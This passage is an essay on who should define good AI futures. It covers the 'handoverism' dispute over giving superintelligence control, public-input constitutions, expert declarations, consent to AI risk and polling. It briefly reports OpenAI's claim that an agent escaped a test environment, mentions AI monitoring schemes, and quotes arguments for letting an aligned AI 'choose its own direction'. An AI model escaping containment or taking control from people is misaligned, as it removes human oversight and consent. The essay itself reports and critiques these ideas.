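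The wishes may never agree, for the reasons Moorhouse and MacAskill give. Even a vote might not settle the matter. Suppose one third of people rank three futures A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so whichever future the AI picks, most people would prefer another.

The result may also depend on how the AI idealises people. Someone who learns more facts before resolving the contradictions in their values may end up with different values than if they had done the reverse, and nobody has shown which order is correct. The designers must also decide whose wishes count. Yudkowsky started with living humans and let their wiser selves decide whether to include others. This is risky for animals and digital minds, because those wiser selves might leave them out. People might also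 feel no loyalty to an idealised self whose advice appals them.

Nobody knows how to compute any of this, or how to check that a machine had computed it correctly. Yudkowsky himself soon considered the document obsolete, and later said the idea was too ambitious for the first advanced AI. The idea is still useful as a description of what people might hope for from an AI they already had good reason to trust.

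### The handover dispute

The definition of viatopia doesn't require humans to stay in charge. If a benevolent superintelligence would produce a near-best future, a society that gave it control could meet the 50% threshold. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a similar idea. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as writing that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

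Teslo answers that it is unclear how people could establish such a thing, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. The objection about consent holds even if the machine is wise. Calling an AI "fully aligned" also assumes an answer to the question people wanted to ask, because an AI has to be aligned with somebody's values, and people's values conflict.

By the autumn of 2026, this idea was known as handoverism, and critics were accusing AI companies of planning for it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. He cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports this, though that figure is one writer's impression and not a survey result. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at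 Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would take over from people as the driving force of society. He said that people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball later published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own view, not OpenAI's.

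Anthropic became the main target of criticism on November 25, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some of the company's employees think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons. An old company slide described "a utopia ruled by god in a box". But Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

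Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes", and accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control while building the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). But Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

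Those remarks are weak evidence that Amodei wants AI to rule, since most of them concern particular jobs. The slide is even weaker evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, traced it to a 2023 presentation that he doubts the company ever fully approved, and found Amodei's denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

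Amodei's distinction between governing and finishing tasks is sound for any single task. A city council that lets AI control the traffic lights can take back control the next week. But if AI also writes the budget, runs the police and advises every councillor, there may be nobody left who could do these jobs without it. The council could still legally vote to take back control, but the vote would then have no practical effect. This could happen without anyone deciding to hand over control. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, observes that organisations have succeeded by giving more and more of themselves to machines, whatever their original goals.

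In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI says that in September it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

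Even a well-enforced limit on AI capability would solve only part of the problem, because fifty million AI systems no cleverer than their supervisors could still end up running most of a country. OpenAI proposes to measure capability by how well a model predicts text, which roughly measures how clever a system is, but not how many decisions people have given it.

Mowshowitz concludes that the companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful. He would use trusted AI systems to monitor the others and keep any misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. He says this would require a cap on the speed of progress, but he doesn't know a good way to set one. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human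 intelligence, but they don't say how society would decide.

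## Who should define the goal, and what does varied expertise add?

If society is going to decide how powerful superintelligence should become, it needs a way to do so. So far, most of the people describing good futures have been unelected technologists and philosophers. An obvious remedy is to ask a wider range of people, though they can contribute very different things.

If the residents of a valley are arguing about whether to build a dam, an engineer can work out whether it would hold. A farmer may know that the yearly flood keeps the fields fertile, which the engineer never thought to ask about. But neither has the right to decide for everyone else, so the residents have to decide by a vote or some other process they accept.

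Choosing a goal for AI requires facts about what is possible, knowledge of what an activity is for, and the authority to decide. Experts can have the facts, and they often know better than anyone what their own work is for, but this doesn't give them authority over other people's lives. Public authority can't replace expertise either, since a referendum can't establish whether an AI model is deceiving its testers.

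### 150 experts and six futures

The World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting in Davos, started a project on good AI futures in April 2020. The organisers assumed that AI would eventually do most of what people now call work, and asked what a desirable economy would then look like. For the resulting report, the World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* (2021), they held workshops and interviews with more than 150 people, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the science-fiction writer Ken Liu. Russell and Susskind (2021), in *6 positive AI visions for the future of work*, summarise the six scenarios that came out of it:

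| Scenario | What happens | One way to pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prosperity | The world economy grows tenfold and people everywhere share the gains | A global tax regime |
| Realigned companies | Large companies build AI that benefits humanity, without excessive power | New forms of ownership and antitrust policy |
| Flexible labour markets | People get time and help to move into new professions | Retraining and stronger safety nets |
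| Human-centric AI | Society decides against excessive automation | Taxes on automation |
| Fulfilling jobs | Machines take over unsafe and boring tasks | Stronger unions and workers on company boards |
| Civic empowerment | People need to work less and find wellbeing in unpaid activities | A universal basic income |

The participants split over whether the end of traditional work would be good. Some thought it would free people to explore, volunteer and improve themselves, and usually wanted a basic income to pay for it. Others considered a basic income an admission of failure, because it assumes that most people will have nothing of economic value to offer. They expected people to earn a living from services that customers prefer to get from a human, such as therapy and tutoring. Both groups wanted a radical change in education, so they could have worked together for some time without agreeing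 on the final goal.

More economists wouldn't have ended the argument. An economist can estimate what a basic income would cost, or how many people would pay extra for a human tutor, but whether life without a job is a liberation or a loss is a different kind of question. The organisers had also leaned towards an answer while the workshops were still going on. In *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?*, Russell and Bouée listed full employment among "the outcomes we want", though a participant who looked forward to the end of employment might have objected to being included in that "we".

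In 2022 the Future of Life Institute held a competition that asked teams to invent a world in 2045 where people live well alongside AGI. Each team had to write a timeline, with at least two events and one statistic for every year, and two short stories about a day in someone's life. *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022) reported 144 entries, 20 finalists and prizes of up to $140,000. To describe an ordinary day, a team has to decide who still goes to work and who looks after the children, which essays by company leaders can leave out.

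The contest's rules excluded major wars and catastrophes, so every entrant had to assume that the transition went well. One entrant told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop as fast as it did in their own story and for people to handle it well enough to survive. The seven academics behind one of the second-placed worlds found it hard to agree on a single future, even a fictional one, and had to work out how to do so as they went along.

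### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans help choose rules for a chatbot. The sample roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), participants could vote on proposed rules or add their own on Polis, an online platform for large discussions. They cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers turned the widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model is trained to follow.

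Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, compared a model trained on instructions written by the public with one trained on the company's own. The public's model was less biased across nine social dimensions and performed its tasks equally well. Ordinary people can therefore write instructions that work, and a company can use them without making its product worse.

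The method is less useful for choosing between conflicting goals. Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike and looks for statements that all the groups support, which leaves out whatever they disagree about. For example, participants were divided over whether an AI should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so the public constitution didn't settle it. Anthropic also wrote the question participants were asked and was free to ignore their answer.

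The Collective Intelligence Project has since gone beyond the United States with its Global Dialogues, which regularly ask about 1,000 people from dozens of countries about AI. In the 2025 rounds, participants tended to trust their chatbots more than their elected representatives, which complicates the hope that elected governments will set limits on AI. A thousand people is also a very small sample of the world. If it matched the world's population, it would include about 180 people from India and one from Sweden. An online survey also misses the more than two billion people who are offline.

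### What is a famous problem for?

Mathematicians recently gave a clear example of practitioners knowing something outsiders had missed. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies use their subject. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics a week earlier. The medallists accept in their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to the companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

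When people solved a famous mathematical problem, they usually had to invent new methods. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the proof, until students could learn it from a textbook. A solution was therefore a reliable sign that understanding had grown. If a company's AI produces the proof and the company rushes to announce it, the problem is solved but the understanding may never follow. Counting solved problems could then make mathematics look healthier than it is.

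Failed attempts can teach people a lot too. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, remembers trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He made no progress, but he noticed a pattern in the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125. The differences between them are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are always 6. When he later studied the subject, he understood it much better because he had played with it himself. He wouldn't have found the pattern if he had got the proof from a machine.

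Despite this, Gowers, a Fields medallist himself, declined to sign. He thinks mathematicians range from those who want understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand, and he doesn't want to tell a large fraction of them that their temperament is wrong. Others went further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that nobody mourns the skill of working out longitude by hand now that satellites do it. M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they should have started with their own institutions, since universities have for years rewarded people for the number of papers they publish.

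Practitioners know a lot about what their work is for, but they still disagree about it. Doğan's complaint also shows that a profession's habits can undermine its purpose, so outsiders should listen carefully to practitioners without simply obeying them. Mathematicians have a strong claim to decide how to train their students and whom to honour, but a much weaker claim to decide whether an engineer who needs a theorem should have to wait until somebody understands it.

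The drafting of the medallists' declaration also illustrates how fast progress can leave less time for consultation. Mathematicians had already produced the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) that June, with the backing of the International Mathematical Union. One of its organisers told Leiden University (2026) that people with different views had worked on it for several months before reaching consensus on the main points. The medallists wrote theirs in about a week, and Tao regretted that there was no time for a more consultative process. More than 7,200 people had signed by September 16, but they were self-selected, so their number doesn't show what most mathematicians think.

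### When a varied team beats an able one

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page found that a randomly chosen team of problem solvers could beat a team of the best individuals. People who want more voices in decisions about technology often cite this mathematical result.

Two people who search differently can do better together than two copies of the better searcher. Suppose ten possible solutions stand in a ring and score 40, 30, 60, 20, 50, 70, 10, 45, 90 and 80. Ann keeps looking two places ahead and moves there if the score is higher. Bob does the same but looks three places ahead. Averaged over all ten starting places, Ann ends up with 68 and Bob with 63.5, so Ann is the better solver. A team of two Anns still averages 68, because both get stuck in the same places. But if Ann and Bob take turns, each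 starting where the other stopped, they average 80. Starting from the first solution, Ann gets stuck at 60, and Bob then gets from there to 90.

Hong and Page ran a larger version of this, with 2,000 solutions and random scores up to 100. A random team of ten averaged about 94.5, and a team of the ten best individuals about 92.6. Hong and Page also proved a general theorem under several assumptions. No solver can find the best solution from every starting point. Wherever a team gets stuck short of the best solution, somebody in the pool can improve on the team's answer. The pool must also be so large that the top performers are nearly identical and a team of them is hardly better than one person.

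The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls the argument "fundamentally flawed" and a misuse of mathematics. The theorem's conclusion is largely built into its assumptions. For any solution except the best, a big enough random team will include somebody who can improve on it, so the team always reaches the best one. A team of near-copies of one solver sometimes fails, because the theorem assumes that every solver sometimes fails when working alone. The theorem therefore compares a team that always succeeds with one that doesn't, so it doesn't help decide whom to put on a real committee.

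The simulation has a different weakness. Its scores are random, so a solution next to a good one is no more likely to be good than any other, and skill on one problem is little guide to skill on the next. When other researchers used smoother scores, as most real problems probably have, teams of the best performers did better than diverse teams, although diverse teams could still come out ahead if the solvers had enough different methods. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* repeated the original work and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

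Even if the result were secure, it would apply only to people who agree on the scores, as Ann and Bob do when they both want the highest number. Suppose instead that Ann wants the freest future and Bob wants the most equal one. Ann moves the team to a freer future, Bob moves it back to a more equal one, and they never stop. Adding more people with different ideas of a good future makes it even harder to finish.

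Varied groups can still help people who disagree about values, because somebody may think of an option that suits both sides or, as the medallists did, notice a loss the others had overlooked. These are good reasons to invite novelists, nurses and mathematicians to the discussion, but they don't settle who should decide if it ends without agreement.

### Who gains from the warnings?

AI companies already have a great deal of practical authority because they decide what to build next. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that talk of superintelligence gives them more. He points out that the loudest warnings come from the people building the systems. By making a hypothetical catastrophe the main subject of debate, he writes, they have become "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that in his account requires huge investment, little regulation and a small number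 of people in charge. The debate gives much less attention to warehouse workers whose every movement is tracked by an algorithm.

O'Sullivan is right that a warning can benefit the person who gives it, but that motive doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Some of the people now giving the warning also have nothing obvious to gain. Green (2026) reports in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that 42 mathematicians who belong to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president in September about the speed of AI development. They state in the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* that none of them has "any significant involvement with AI companies". Tao supported the letter but couldn't sign it because he had worked with the industry.

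Green argues that mathematicians can see the pace of AI progress more clearly than most scientists. They can certainly judge it in their own subject, where AI has been solving problems they had worked on for years. They know less about whether AI might escape human control, since that isn't a mathematical question.

O'Sullivan's charge about regulation has held up less well, because several company leaders have asked for more regulation since the summer of 2026. Critics such as Karpf suspect that the new rules would protect the leading companies, which would support O'Sullivan's larger point about authority. Someone can give a sincere and correct warning without being entitled to run the response.

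### Did anyone agree to this?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines that you are in a taxi with your family when the bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks, whereas AI companies are risking eight billion lives and have asked almost none of those people.

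In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. Häggström doesn't want to extend this rule to AI, because one person's refusal would then block any project that affects everyone. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable minimum.

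No large technological change has met this standard. Nobody voted on the printing press or the steam engine. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, a few physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but couldn't completely rule it out, and nobody asked the public before the test went ahead.

This history shows that Häggström's standard is unusual, but not that it is wrong. Most earlier inventions spread slowly enough for people to resist or regulate them, and none except perhaps the atomic bomb threatened everyone at once. Governments have also sometimes asked their citizens. In 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a completed nuclear power station, which has never run. But that was one country deciding about its own power supply, and no institution could hold such a vote for the whole world. Treaties between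 governments are the nearest substitute, but people in many countries can't choose their government.

A different objection, from Decker's *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that a small risk to others can't be enough to condemn an action, since anyone who drives to work might run somebody over. Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to matter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept for the sake of continued AI development, and gave his own as 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one model at a time. People who consent to one release haven't consented to later ones, and if every new release carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 of them.

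Waiting also harms people, who haven't consented either, and this is the harder problem for Häggström. Under majority rule, healthy people could vote to delay a technology that might have saved the dying. Most people think it is worse to put someone in danger than to fail to rescue them, which supports a higher standard for launching superintelligence than for waiting. But a government that enforces a delay stops others from attempting a rescue, which is more than failing to help. Exempting medical AI from the delay would weaken this objection.

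Consent also has to be informed. A surgeon can usually tell a patient the odds, but estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%, and Verdon puts it near zero. Voters can't resolve this disagreement themselves, and companies withhold some of the best evidence about their own systems. Publishing that evidence would be a modest step towards consent and wouldn't require a global vote.

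### What people tell pollsters

Americans would probably vote for slower AI development today. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted on September 24–28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. As worded in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) answered "too fast".

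The question covers AI in general, so someone could answer "too fast" because of data centres or lost jobs without thinking about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute asked about superintelligence more directly in a poll published in October 2025. Of 2,000 American adults, 64% didn't want anyone to develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, so its wording deserves some suspicion, but the result fits the AP-NORC poll.

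Americans also want the benefits AI might bring. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose anything else. The most common fear was job losses, at 64%. Wanting the cures is compatible with thinking that development is too fast. Neither survey measured how many years people would wait for a cure in exchange for a given gain in safety, so a government can't determine from these results which speed to choose.

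Americans can't easily express a view through elections either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% thought neither party would do a good job. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Most people evidently don't feel they have to choose between the distant dangers and the present ones that O'Sullivan worries about.

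A majority of the world's people might answer differently. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, but only 16% of South Koreans were. China wasn't in that survey, but in a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. People can like AI products and still refuse to risk everyone's life, so these figures don't predict how either country would vote on superintelligence.
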